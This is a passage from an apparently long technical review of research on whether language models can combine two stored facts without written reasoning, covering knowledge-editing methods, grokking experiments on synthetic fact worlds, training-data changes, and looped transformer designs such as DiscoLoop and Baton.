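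In a sample of 200 errors by LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent it gave no real answer, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it produced something wrong or irrelevant. Edits to popular entities were much less accurate. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 5.5 per cent for popular entities, compared with 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

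The best method Cohen and colleagues tested put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. LLaMA averaged 29 points more with this method than with ROME. Putting facts in the prompt also beat ordinary fine-tuning in the tests of reversed facts.

### Newer editors

Later methods do better on some consequences of an edit and still fail on others. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests of two newer editors, SUIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 popular entities from RippleEdits. With both, the edit always carried over to other names for the same entity. The edited models answered 50 and 48 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but none when it came second, as in the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

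Shi found the same weakness in AlphaEdit. Models edited with it correctly answered 2 to 12 per cent of questions in which they had to work out the subject of the edited fact. AlphaEdit writes to early feed-forward layers and ties the edit to the subject's name, so the result is what we would expect from the layer-freezing experiment. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes fixing this by writing the same edit separately into every layer from the 5th to the 20th, so that a copy is available wherever it is needed.

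Ordinary fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. In Shi's tests, fine-tuned models answered correctly 81 to 89 per cent of the time when the new fact came last, but only 30 per cent when it came first. The high score is weaker evidence of combining facts than it looks, because each model had just spent 40 passes learning to write one new name, and that name is the answer when the new fact comes last. When the new fact came first, 25 to 56 per cent of the errors were the new name itself, such as "Japan" in answer to a question about a head of state.

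An average over both kinds of question therefore depends on how many there are of each. Of the 300 two-hop questions that Shi used to test Qwen2.5 on the MQuAKE data, 241 ended in the new fact, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 71 per cent overall. CaKE, a 2025 method that adds practice questions written by another model, scored 75 per cent overall but only 27 per cent when the new fact came first. LEGIBLE scored 71 per cent on those harder questions. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scores on the harder questions rose to 38 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 78 per cent for LEGIBLE.

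LEGIBLE still damages nearby knowledge. Depending on the model, it preserved 46 to 66 per cent of the correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 26 to 42 per cent, and AlphaEdit preserved nearly all.

### From fine-tuned facts to pretrained ones

A failure on facts taught by fine-tuning can also occur with facts learned in ordinary training. The reversal curse, for example, appears in fine-tuned models, in models trained from scratch on invented biographies, and in estimates of what models learn from ordinary training text. The failure to combine two facts carries over only partly, since models do combine many natural facts, though how often depends heavily on the bridge entity. The chance-level scores for invented couples therefore don't reliably show what a model can do with well-known facts. Successes are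 more informative, because a single clean one shows that latent combination is possible.

Whether a model can use a fact may depend on how varied the training text is, not on whether the text came before or during fine-tuning. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented biographies answered forward questions well when the biographies varied in wording and order. Without that variation, models that had seen each person 1,350 times in pretraining recalled the text with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but could answer almost no questions about people left out of the fine-tuning.

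Shi found signs that pretrained facts also suffer from a poorly represented bridge. Shi used LEGIBLE to reteach Qwen2.5-7B the first fact in chains it already knew. Accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent on two-hop questions whose wordings and second facts were not in this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57 per cent. So ordinary fine-tuning can make a fact harder to use, but part of the original failure existed before any fine-tuning.

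Pretrained facts also differ in how well they support new learning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as a place's continent, and replaced each answer with a random animal. They taught a model the emblems of places in an invented novel, such as a crab for Italy, and then asked about places it had not seen in training. The model was never told that the animals stood for continents, so it could do well only by using what it already knew about geography.

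The researchers repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's state at the subject's name. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the new relation. The model's ability to recall the original fact had a weaker correlation with that success, 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the classifier's accuracy. The results show that two facts a model recalls equally well can differ greatly in what it can learn from them. However, these are correlations across relations, so they do not prove that being more readable to the classifier makes a fact easier to learn from.

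## Whether much longer training teaches composition

Small networks sometimes fit their training data perfectly, keep failing on new examples for a long time, and then begin to get them right, a pattern researchers call grokking. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether grokking would teach a transformer to answer two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, without written steps. It did, but only for facts that the training data had already used in other two-hop questions.

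### Fifty times as many steps

The researchers built a world of 2,000 entities linked at random. Each entity has 20 relations to others, drawn from a list of 200, which makes 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one meaningless token, so the network can learn about them only from its training examples.

The two-hop training questions used 38,000 of the facts, called in-distribution facts. The other 2,000, the out-of-distribution facts, appeared in training only on their own. This is like learning who performed "Imagine" and whom Lennon married without seeing either fact used in a longer question.

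An 8-layer transformer, modelled on GPT-2, was trained from scratch on all the single facts, plus 7.2 two-hop questions for every in-distribution fact. After about 14,000 steps, it had more than 99 per cent accuracy on its training examples. Its accuracy on new two-hop questions about in-distribution facts had not exceeded 9.2 per cent by then, but it kept rising with further training and approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on questions that joined two out-of-distribution facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

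Each step used 512 examples, so the network needed about 23 passes through the data to fit it and more than 1,100 to generalise. The delay depended on the mix of training data. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training questions. Adding entities while keeping the mix constant did not shorten the delay. Larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Two-token names, which stopped Wang and Sun's transformers from reversing facts, only slowed this network down.

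The successes count as level 3 access on the four-level scale because the network trained on other two-hop questions but never on the ones in the test.

### What forms inside the network

Wang and colleagues tracked the change with the logit lens and activation patching. In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the state at the first relation holds the bridge entity, while the state at the second relation still represents only that relation. The layers above then combine the two states and look up the second fact. For the tokens "Imagine, performer, spouse", the state at "performer" would hold Lennon by layer 5, and the upper layers would combine it with the state at "spouse" to retrieve Yoko Ono.

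When the network had only just fitted its training data, the bridge could already be read at layer 5, but changing the state that held it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew as accuracy on new questions rose. The researchers infer that the network first memorised each two-hop question with its answer, and only later built the second lookup in its upper layers.

### Counting what each method stores

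A network that has memorised everything already fits its training data, so its errors give it little reason to change. Wang and colleagues explain the switch by economy. Training favours solutions that need smaller weights, partly because of weight decay, and a network that composes has fewer items to store. With 7.2 two-hop questions for each of 38,000 facts, there are 273,600 of them in the training data:

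| Method | Single facts | Two-hop answers | Second copy of the facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 40,000 | 273,600 | none | 313,600 |
| Composing | 40,000 | none | at most 40,000 | at most 80,000 |

Composition needs a second copy of the stored facts in the higher layers, because the lower layers have already run by the time the network has computed the bridge entity.

Each in-distribution fact is the second step of about seven training questions on average, so one extra copy of it in the upper layers replaces about seven memorised answers. An out-of-distribution fact is the second step of no training questions, so a copy would take up space without replacing any memorised answers, and training never creates one. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the grokked network still finds the right bridge when a question joins two out-of-distribution facts. However, its upper layers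 have no copy of the second fact to retrieve.

The argument also explains why the data mix matters. With 18 questions per fact, memorising requires storing 724,000 items, about nine times as many as composing, and the network generalises almost at once. Adding entities raises both totals in proportion, which is why it makes no difference. The researchers also predicted that stronger weight decay would speed up grokking, and it did. The count is a rough proxy, since it assumes that every item takes the same storage, and nobody measured the storage directly.

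### Comparisons need only one copy

The same kind of network can generalise fully on a different task. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities a value for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a transformer to compare pairs of entities, for example to predict whether one was younger than, older than or the same age as the other. It again needed training long after it fit the training data perfectly, but this time it also learned to compare entities whose facts had appeared in training only individually, not in comparisons.

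When the network compares two ages, neither lookup depends on the other. It retrieves both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compares them in higher layers. One copy of each fact is therefore enough, and the out-of-distribution facts are stored in the same place as the rest. Greenblatt's results on commercial models show a similar difference between adding two recalled numbers and using the sum for another lookup.

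In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' ages and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The grokked network compared the entities correctly 99.3 per cent of the time and had inferred most of the missing ages, although it was never trained to predict them. This shows that long training can store facts in a network's weights that the training data only implied. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored between 11 and 37 per cent, while guessing would score 33. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

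### Only an unfamiliar second fact causes failure

The out-of-distribution questions in the original experiment joined two facts that the network had never used in combination, so they couldn't show which of the two was to blame. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the positions separately. Researchers repeated their test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* with the same numbers of facts and questions as above, and trained for 3.5 million steps:

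| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | over 80% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | almost zero |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | almost zero |

Of the abilities in the top two rows, the network first learned to combine in-distribution facts, and much later learned to make combinations that start from an out-of-distribution fact.

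In another test relevant to the counting argument, Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain in-distribution facts as the second step. The network then failed all new questions that needed those facts second, though it could still use them first. Facts that had appeared more often as a second step became usable there sooner. Whether the network can use a fact in a given step therefore depends on whether it was trained on that fact in that step.

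An unfamiliar first fact is easier because a token can't use information from later tokens. The two-hop question about "Imagine" is identical to the single question up to the word "performer", so learning the single fact shapes the same state that the two-hop question will use. The upper layers can work with that state once it resembles the states they processed in training for the same bridge entity.

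In the 2026 experiment, researchers tracked this resemblance during training by replacing the layer-5 state in a two-hop question with the state for the same bridge reached from a different single fact. Early in training, the swap usually destroyed the answer. Later it became harmless, first for states reached from in-distribution facts and then for those reached from out-of-distribution facts, and each change coincided with the matching rise in accuracy. Ye and colleagues found this alignment when 80 per cent of the facts were in-distribution, but not when 50 or 30 per cent were. They regard it as a by-product of the shared input, not as evidence that the network has learned a general rule.

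They also found that a readable bridge is a poor sign of reasoning. While their network was still memorising and could not answer new two-hop questions, they could already use the logit lens to read the right bridge at layer 5 in 92 per cent of in-distribution cases.

### What single facts teach the upper layers

The counting argument explains why training never puts a second copy of some facts in the upper layers. The linear-map test from the 2026 study, described earlier, suggests that training on single facts teaches those layers only to convert a finished answer into output.

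Attention-blocking experiments also support this. On a single-fact question, stopping the last token from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect, because the model had already found the answer in earlier layers. On a two-hop question, stopping it from attending to the bridge in those layers cut accuracy to nearly zero. A network that sees Lennon's marriage only as a single fact is therefore not trained to look it up from layer 6 onwards.

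One remedy is to train the upper layers directly to recall the out-of-distribution single facts. After the 3.5 million steps of ordinary training, the researchers collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation, fed them into layer 6 in pairs, and trained the upper layers to answer the single facts from them. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts. After 7,750 steps, accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run.

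Less careful versions showed a trade-off. When the researchers fed ordinary input vectors into layer 5 after each pass through the data, the network scored nearly 100 per cent on questions where only the second fact was out-of-distribution. But accuracy fell from over 80 to about 6 per cent when only the first fact was out-of-distribution, and reached only 4 per cent when both were. Training the lower and upper halves separately on single facts raised accuracy to 25 per cent when only the first was and 15 per cent when both were. The researchers prefer a network that runs the same layers twice, which removes the need for two copies.

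### Changing only the training data

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the problem in a small world by changing the training data instead of the network. A single fact such as "Lennon, spouse" normally fills the first two positions of the input, but in a two-hop question the network holds the bridge at position two and reads the second relation at position three. They showed each single fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moves "Lennon" to position two and "spouse" to position three.

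With 200 entities and 20 relations, an ordinary 8-layer transformer went from near zero to complete accuracy on questions that joined two out-of-distribution facts. All three parts of the training data were necessary:

- When only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the shifted format, the network failed on them. The in-distribution facts had to appear in it too.
- When only some out-of-distribution facts appeared in it, accuracy rose only part of the way.
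- Without any two-hop training questions, the network could not answer new two-hop questions about either group.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the in-distribution facts link the new format to the two-hop questions, and that the out-of-distribution facts benefit because they share the format. This remains a hypothesis because they report accuracy but not the internal circuit. In the full world of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose more slowly and was still incomplete when training stopped. Shifting only some of the out-of-distribution facts in that world produced no gain. The method also depends on the second fact always being in the same position, which ordinary sentences don't guarantee.

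A simpler addition to the training data produces correct answers in a different way. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on single facts and examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself, much like the "A is A" sentences that Ma and colleagues used for reversal. The training data contained no two-hop questions. With one relation for each hop, several kinds of transformer answered almost all two-hop questions correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine.

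Their analysis of a one-layer model traces the success to a direct association between the starting entity and the answer, so the network does not do a two-step lookup. As in the case of Alice and Bob, training tends toward weights with a small nuclear norm, and the weights with the smallest norm give the starting entity some of the bridge's association with the answer. When Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples in their own world, where either hop could use any of 20 relations, two-hop accuracy stayed at zero.

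### Whether the long wait is necessary

Long training may only make up for missing examples. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights across layers, which can eventually handle out-of-distribution facts. Their network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity became readable on out-of-distribution questions, and accuracy levelled off after about a million steps.

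They then added two-hop questions that paired each out-of-distribution fact with in-distribution ones, using it as both the first and the second hop. Within 300,000 training steps, the network could answer questions joining two out-of-distribution facts, and it did so through the same readable bridge. He and colleagues conclude that the path for in-distribution facts forms early, and that training takes so long because the remaining facts must be brought into it. A developer with enough two-hop examples could stop training much sooner and get an equivalent model.

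Accuracy alone can also mislead. Adding examples that used the out-of-distribution facts only as the second step raised accuracy late in training, as in grokking, but the network reached its answers without a readable bridge. The missing bridge alone would be weak evidence that the network was not composing, given the warning from Ye and colleagues about readable bridges. But when He and colleagues taught this network new facts, it memorised them and could not combine them with old ones, which the other networks could partly do.

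Even the best networks transferred only part of the skill to new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones to prevent forgetting. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combination. When the new fact came second, they identified the entity linking the two facts but still failed to reach the answer. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples of the new facts in combination. The researchers tested only networks with shared weights and warn that the findings may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

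### Three and four hops

The results so far concern two hops, and each further hop multiplies the examples a network needs. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented profiles of 500 people with 20 relations each. Questions took the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The tests used new combinations of relations and starting names, but the individual facts appeared in many training questions, so these are in-distribution results.

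The table gives the smallest number of training questions that worked among the amounts they tried:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of all possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was 5 per cent for three hops and 6 per cent for four. The network generalises, since the share of possible questions it needs for training falls as hops are added, but the number it needs grows about tenfold with each hop. This growth comes mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the network to learn four-hop questions.

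Starting with two-hop questions and adding longer ones in stages cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped only a little. With staged training, the network first builds the layers that find early bridges and then extends them. It still needed more four-hop questions than three-hop ones.

The networks answered hop by hop. Changing the state that held the first bridge mattered most in the first layer, changing the second bridge mattered in the second and third layers, and later bridges mattered higher up. Yao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of layers L for k hops:

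L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

where p is the number of bits in each number the network stores, d is the length of a state, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. In their questions the relations come before the name, so the network processes the whole chain of relations without knowing where it starts. Attention must then carry a description of the entire chain to the last few tokens. Each head can carry only so many bits, and in the worst case the description grows with every hop.

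The limit is far too loose to explain the experiments. For the small GPT-2, with states of length 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the formula's denominator is about 1.2 million, so it would allow a single layer to handle a chain of a million hops. The proof also assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting name. It shows that the number of layers needed must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops. The evidence that depth matters at two, three or four hops comes from the experiments.

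### Ordinary pretraining

These worlds are artificial, and the results of a direct measurement on ordinary text are discouraging. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests transformers and models that replace attention with a fixed-size running memory, all with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Most had trained on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. None had received the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

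The test put all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave the birth years of three people, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 per cent. Every model scored within five points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. When the prompt stated the answer outright, all the models found it at least 99 per cent of the time, so they could read the sentences but not follow the link between them.

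This result is weak evidence about models with more training, since the large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question of this general kind. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple reasoning examples into pretraining well before one trillion tokens, while the model is still acquiring its knowledge. This is consistent with the small-network results, in which two-hop examples taught the upper layers to look facts up. The 64 training runs in the paper did not test this recommendation.

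Fine-tuned pretrained models show a similar split by position. Balesni and colleagues' models sometimes combined an invented first fact with a natural second one, but they could not combine two invented facts from separate documents, where the second fact had never served as a second step in training. Unlike the small networks, which failed completely, the OLMo-7B model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned made some use of new facts in the second position, perhaps because ordinary text gives a model far more varied practice than a random network of tokens does.

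In other respects, the small networks were trained under favorable conditions. They passed over the same data more than a thousand times, in a fixed format, with seven or more two-hop questions for every fact. Ordinary text probably provides similar practice for famous people, whose facts constantly appear in combination, but far less for obscure ones. Ye and colleagues offer their findings only as preliminary guidance for large models, which hold much richer and more entangled knowledge. If the guidance holds, the best predictor of whether a model can use a fact as a second step would be how often the fact was used that way in its training text. None of these studies measured that in real text.

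## Networks that run the same layers twice

A looped transformer applies one stack of layers to its input several times before it writes a token. If f stands for the whole stack and h₀ for the token vectors of the input, the network computes

h₁ = f(h₀), h₂ = f(h₁), and so on,

and predicts the next token from the last of these states. Each application of the stack is a loop.

Running the same layers twice should let a network retrieve a fact even when it identifies the subject after the layer that stores the fact. If only layer 6 stores the link from Lennon to his wife and the network identifies Lennon at layer 12, layer 6 can retrieve Yoko Ono when it runs again in the second loop. The network therefore needs only one copy of the fact. Two loops of four layers take as much computation as eight separate layers but use about half the weights.

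Back-patching also gives a trained model a second pass through some of its layers, but only at a place the experimenter picks. Looping gives every state a second pass, in training as well as at test time, so the layers can adapt to processing their own output.

### Joining facts that training never joined

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea in a world built like the one in the grokking experiments, with the same numbers of entities (2,000), facts and two-hop training questions. They trained separate networks that ran a four-layer stack 1, 2, 4 or 8 times.

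The network with one loop, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, never learned to answer questions that joined two out-of-distribution facts. With two loops, accuracy rose and levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four loops, it levelled off after about 2,000 passes and in fewer hours, although each step took twice as much computation. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation as two loops, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained.

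The looped networks still needed long training. They first memorised their training questions, then learned to answer new questions about in-distribution facts, and only much later those about out-of-distribution facts. Even 2,000 passes through this data take about 1.2 million training steps.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also reports a test of looping. With the same numbers of facts and questions, a network that ran four layers twice answered 84 per cent of questions joining two out-of-distribution facts, and a network with a more modern, Llama-style design answered 54 per cent. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of encyclopaedic facts, the two designs scored 66 and 62 per cent. These are large gains from almost zero, but both designs still failed on many questions, even though looping should make every fact available when it is needed.

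### A bridge in the wrong form

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the failures that remain. They built two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The network learned all the facts from both worlds but practised two-hop questions only in the first. The out-of-distribution test used two-hop questions about the second world, where no entity had served as a bridge in training.

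A plain network with two loops scored 71.1 per cent on new questions about the first world but 8.3 per cent on questions about the second. The first lookup worked in both worlds, since the network gave the correct bridge a probability of nearly 100 per cent after the first loop. One loop was also enough to recall every individual fact, so storage wasn't the obstacle.

The trouble was the form in which the second loop received the bridge. The researchers could read "Lennon" from the hidden state passed to that loop, but the layers had learned their facts about Lennon from the token vector that represents his name in the input. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

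To test whether this mattered, they blended the state that held the bridge with the token vector of the network's own best guess, between the two loops:

new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · token vector of the top guess

Accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent with α at 0.1, and accuracy in both worlds approached 100 per cent with α at about 0.5. The researchers changed no weights and didn't use the right answers to choose the vector, though they chose where to apply the blend and tried a range of strengths. This is a clear case of level 2 access on the four-level scale, because the trained network already contained everything needed for the answer, and a small change in how it passed on its own result produced that answer.

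DiscoLoop builds the change into the network. After each loop except the last, it averages the token vectors at every position, weighting each by its predicted probability of being the next token, and adds the result to the state. If nearly all the probability is on Lennon, the average is almost exactly his token vector. In tests by Fu and colleagues, DiscoLoop scored close to 100 per cent in both worlds. On three-hop questions about the second world it scored roughly 65 per cent, while the plain looped network stayed near zero. On a version written in simple English, with sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", it scored around 95 per cent in the second world.

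### Three conditions for using the bridge

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, could not reproduce DiscoLoop's success. They used worlds of the same size and wrote the facts as short sentences, such as "Imagine's performer is Lennon" and "Imagine's performer's spouse is Ono". None of the three networks they tested, an ordinary eight-layer network, a plain looped network and DiscoLoop, ever exceeded 1.2 per cent on questions about the second world. DiscoLoop also failed in the bare-symbol format that its inventors had used.

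This happened because DiscoLoop feeds back the network's guess at every position, including the one that must produce the answer. The network memorised the two-hop training answers in the first loop and copied them in the second. When Zhang and Chen replaced the fed-back guess with a wrong entity, the network gave that entity as its answer to every test question. When they trained DiscoLoop in the original format without feedback at the answer position, two runs reached 97 and 100 per cent on the second world. They don't know how the original runs avoided the copying, and the original paper leaves out the model size and training settings for this task. Its result may well be sound, but it seems to depend on details.

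From these failures they drew three conditions for combining facts that have appeared only singly:

- Both lookups must use the computation that the network learned from single facts.
- The bridge must enter the second lookup as a token vector, the form in which a name enters an ordinary sentence.
- The position that writes the answer must not be able to read back, as a token vector, an answer guessed in the first loop. Otherwise the network can copy the guess, and its training stops exercising the lookup.

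The ordinary network fails because its upper layers differ from its lower ones. The plain looped network fails because it passes the bridge on only as a hidden state, and DiscoLoop fails because it feeds back the answer.

Zhang and Chen then designed the Baton family of looped networks around these conditions. A Baton network gives each position a separate slot. After the first loop, it turns a guess into a token vector, as DiscoLoop does, but writes the vector into the slot instead of adding it to the state. In the second loop, later positions can read the slot, but its own position cannot.

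The three versions differ in where the guess comes from. Baton-H takes it from the ordinary hidden state. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ add a second set of states, each starting from the word "is", so that the network computes at every position as if it were about to complete a single fact. Baton-Q also shifts these states by one position, which lets the answers to single facts leak into a slot that the answer position can read.

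Zhang and Chen changed only the form of the bridge in Baton-Q₀, putting the hidden state into the slot instead of the token vector. They had predicted that this would make the network fail. It still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9 per cent of questions about the second world, but it answered no more than 3 per cent of them correctly. On new questions about the first world, it scored at least 92 per cent. Without the token vector, the network apparently learned a second lookup that worked only for entities it had practised on.

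### Training on answers or on every token

Kohli and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the answer to each question, as did Fu and colleagues in their tests with symbols. Language models learn to predict every token. In the sentence "Imagine's performer's spouse is Ono", answer-only training corrects only the network's prediction of "Ono", while next-token training also corrects its prediction of "spouse", even though any fact about Lennon could have come next.

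The table shows the average accuracy of the Baton networks on questions about the second world, at its highest point and near the end of training.

| Network | Answers only, peak | Answers only, end | Every token, peak | Every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ solve the task when they train only on answers. Baton-Q gets worse even then, because of the leak. Baton-H fails completely with next-token training because the state that should predict "Lennon" is trained to predict "spouse", so the slot doesn't receive the bridge. After Zhang and Chen removed that one target, Baton-H reached 93 per cent but then fell to 6 per cent.

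To find out what in next-token training causes the decline, they split each correction to the network into three parts:

prediction − observed token = (prediction − ideal) + (ideal − training frequency) + (training frequency − observed token)

After "Imagine's performer's", the ideal prediction gives equal probability to every relation Lennon has. The training data contain only a random subset of these continuations. The second part therefore rewards memorising which continuations happen to appear in the training set, and the third is noise that differs from one sentence to the next.

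Removing the noise from Baton-Q₀'s training raised its peak accuracy from 78 to 93 per cent and its final accuracy from 49 to 73 per cent. Also removing the pull towards the accidental frequencies did not help further, with final accuracy at 58 per cent. The decline therefore persists even if the network trains on ideal targets. It vanished when the researchers used ideal targets and dropped the target for the second relation, here "spouse". With ordinary targets, dropping that target raised final accuracy only to 61 per cent.

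In nearly all runs the declining networks still found the bridge for most questions, and they recalled every individual fact about the second world. They lost the ability to do the second lookup, and Zhang and Chen don't know how the extra targets damage it. Stopping training at the peak would avoid much of the loss, but a developer would need test questions about uncombined facts to know when to stop.

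This is a reason for caution about the encouraging results for looped networks, since ordinary text constantly mentions an entity and then says something about it. The evidence comes from networks with 3.4 million parameters and a single sentence pattern. The result also depends somewhat on how the network represents position. With rotary encoding, which is common in current language models, Baton-Q₀'s accuracy fell to 82 per cent even with answer-only training.

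### Why the looped results disagree

Plain looped networks succeed in some of these studies and fail in others. Zhang and Chen suggest that the difference comes from the number of two-hop training questions. The table gives this number per in-distribution fact, and includes a shared-weight network from the original grokking study by Wang and colleagues.

| Study | Two-hop questions per fact | Plain looped network on out-of-distribution questions |
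|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | at most 1.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 4 | at most 7.2% |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | 7.2 | 84%, or 54% with a Llama-style design |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | learned after long training |
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | learned slowly |

With enough practice, a network may learn to produce the bridge in a form its own layers can read, which could explain the consistent pattern. DiscoLoop and Baton are designed to produce the bridge in such a form. In the looped network that scored 84 per cent, the bridge's state after the first loop had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with its token vector, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 in the plain network of Fu and colleagues.

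Two other differences between the studies could explain the split. The studies with more questions held out 5 per cent of the facts in a single world, so an entity in a test question had usually served as a bridge for other facts, which never happened in the two-world studies. Zhang and Chen also ran their main experiments for only 120,000 steps, while the networks of Kohli and colleagues needed more than a million. The ratio of two-hop questions to facts is the most likely explanation, but it is not established, because nobody has raised the ratio to seven per fact in the two-world set-up.

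### Longer chains

A looped network can run more loops at test time than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues used this to test networks on chains longer than any in the training data, in a smaller world of 200 entities. During training, they lengthened the chains by one hop each time the network scored 95 per cent. A network trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and with extra loops at test time it could answer chains of up to 24 hops. Networks trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops. All the facts in these chains had appeared in training questions of two or more hops, so the test measured how well the networks handled longer chains rather than unfamiliar facts.

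As the number of loops increases, the margin by which the network favors the right answer over its nearest rival grows up to a point and then shrinks, which the researchers call overthinking. Training with a randomly varying number of loops slowed the decline.

An early version of the experiment seemed to work far better, with networks trained on up to 40 hops answering 80-hop questions. The researchers found that the last few relations in a chain were often enough to determine the answer, so the networks were ignoring the rest. They removed this shortcut by rebuilding the world so that no two entities shared a target for the same relation.

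Liang, Jin and Pan studied why this ability has a limit in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026). They trained small three-layer looped networks on chains of up to 11 hops and followed the intermediate entities through longer ones. In the design that Kohli and colleagues used, the entities move along the sentence, and each relation in turn comes to hold the entity reached so far. On 29-hop chains, the probability the network gave the correct entity peaked at 0.98 for the fifth hop but only 0.71 for the sixteenth.

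Extra loops can also make the state for an early entity less useful for the next lookup. The state still gave the right name 97 per cent of the time, but its score for supporting that lookup fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a single fixed vector to the state raised the score to 0.70.

The networks also rarely recover from a mistake, so errors accumulate along a chain, and the error rate itself rises with length.

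### Pretrained looped models

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, examined Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their layers four times. They put eight statements such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue" in the prompt and asked what colour was in Bob's box, scoring four possible colours. Between the first loop and the third, accuracy rose from 58 to 94 per cent in the smaller model and from 65 to 99.5 per cent in the larger. Accuracy on questions that needed only one statement was already close to perfect after the first loop, so the later loops mainly helped the models combine statements.

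The researchers also replaced the first loop's attention queries at the answer position with those from the third loop. These queries are the vectors that determine which information attention retrieves. The replacement corrected 90 and 97 per cent of the errors that the third loop would have fixed, compared with 24 and 21 per cent when the queries came from a different question, so the later loops evidently produce better queries.

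On natural two-hop questions, the smaller model improved from 78 to 93 per cent with more loops. Moving its queries had almost no effect, and in the larger model the effect was much weaker than with the boxes. These questions came with the passages that contained the facts, so neither test required recall from the weights. Detkov and colleagues found that ordinary models combine facts far better when the facts are in the prompt than when the models must recall them.

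Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a large pretrained looped model can combine natural facts stored in its weights. Fu and colleagues pretrained a 440-million-parameter DiscoLoop model on 20 billion tokens. It averaged 50.5 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, against 49.3 per cent for a plain looped model, but none of these benchmarks is designed to measure whether a model can combine stored facts. Subramani's results for GPT-6 Astra would be the first such evidence if OpenAI confirmed that the model is looped.

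## Recovering stored facts with reasoning at answer time

Most current models get extra computation by writing a chain of thought before they answer, whereas a looped network runs its layers again. The chain of thought helps with two-hop questions because it puts the bridge entity into the input. It also helps with questions that need only one fact, even though these can't be broken into steps.

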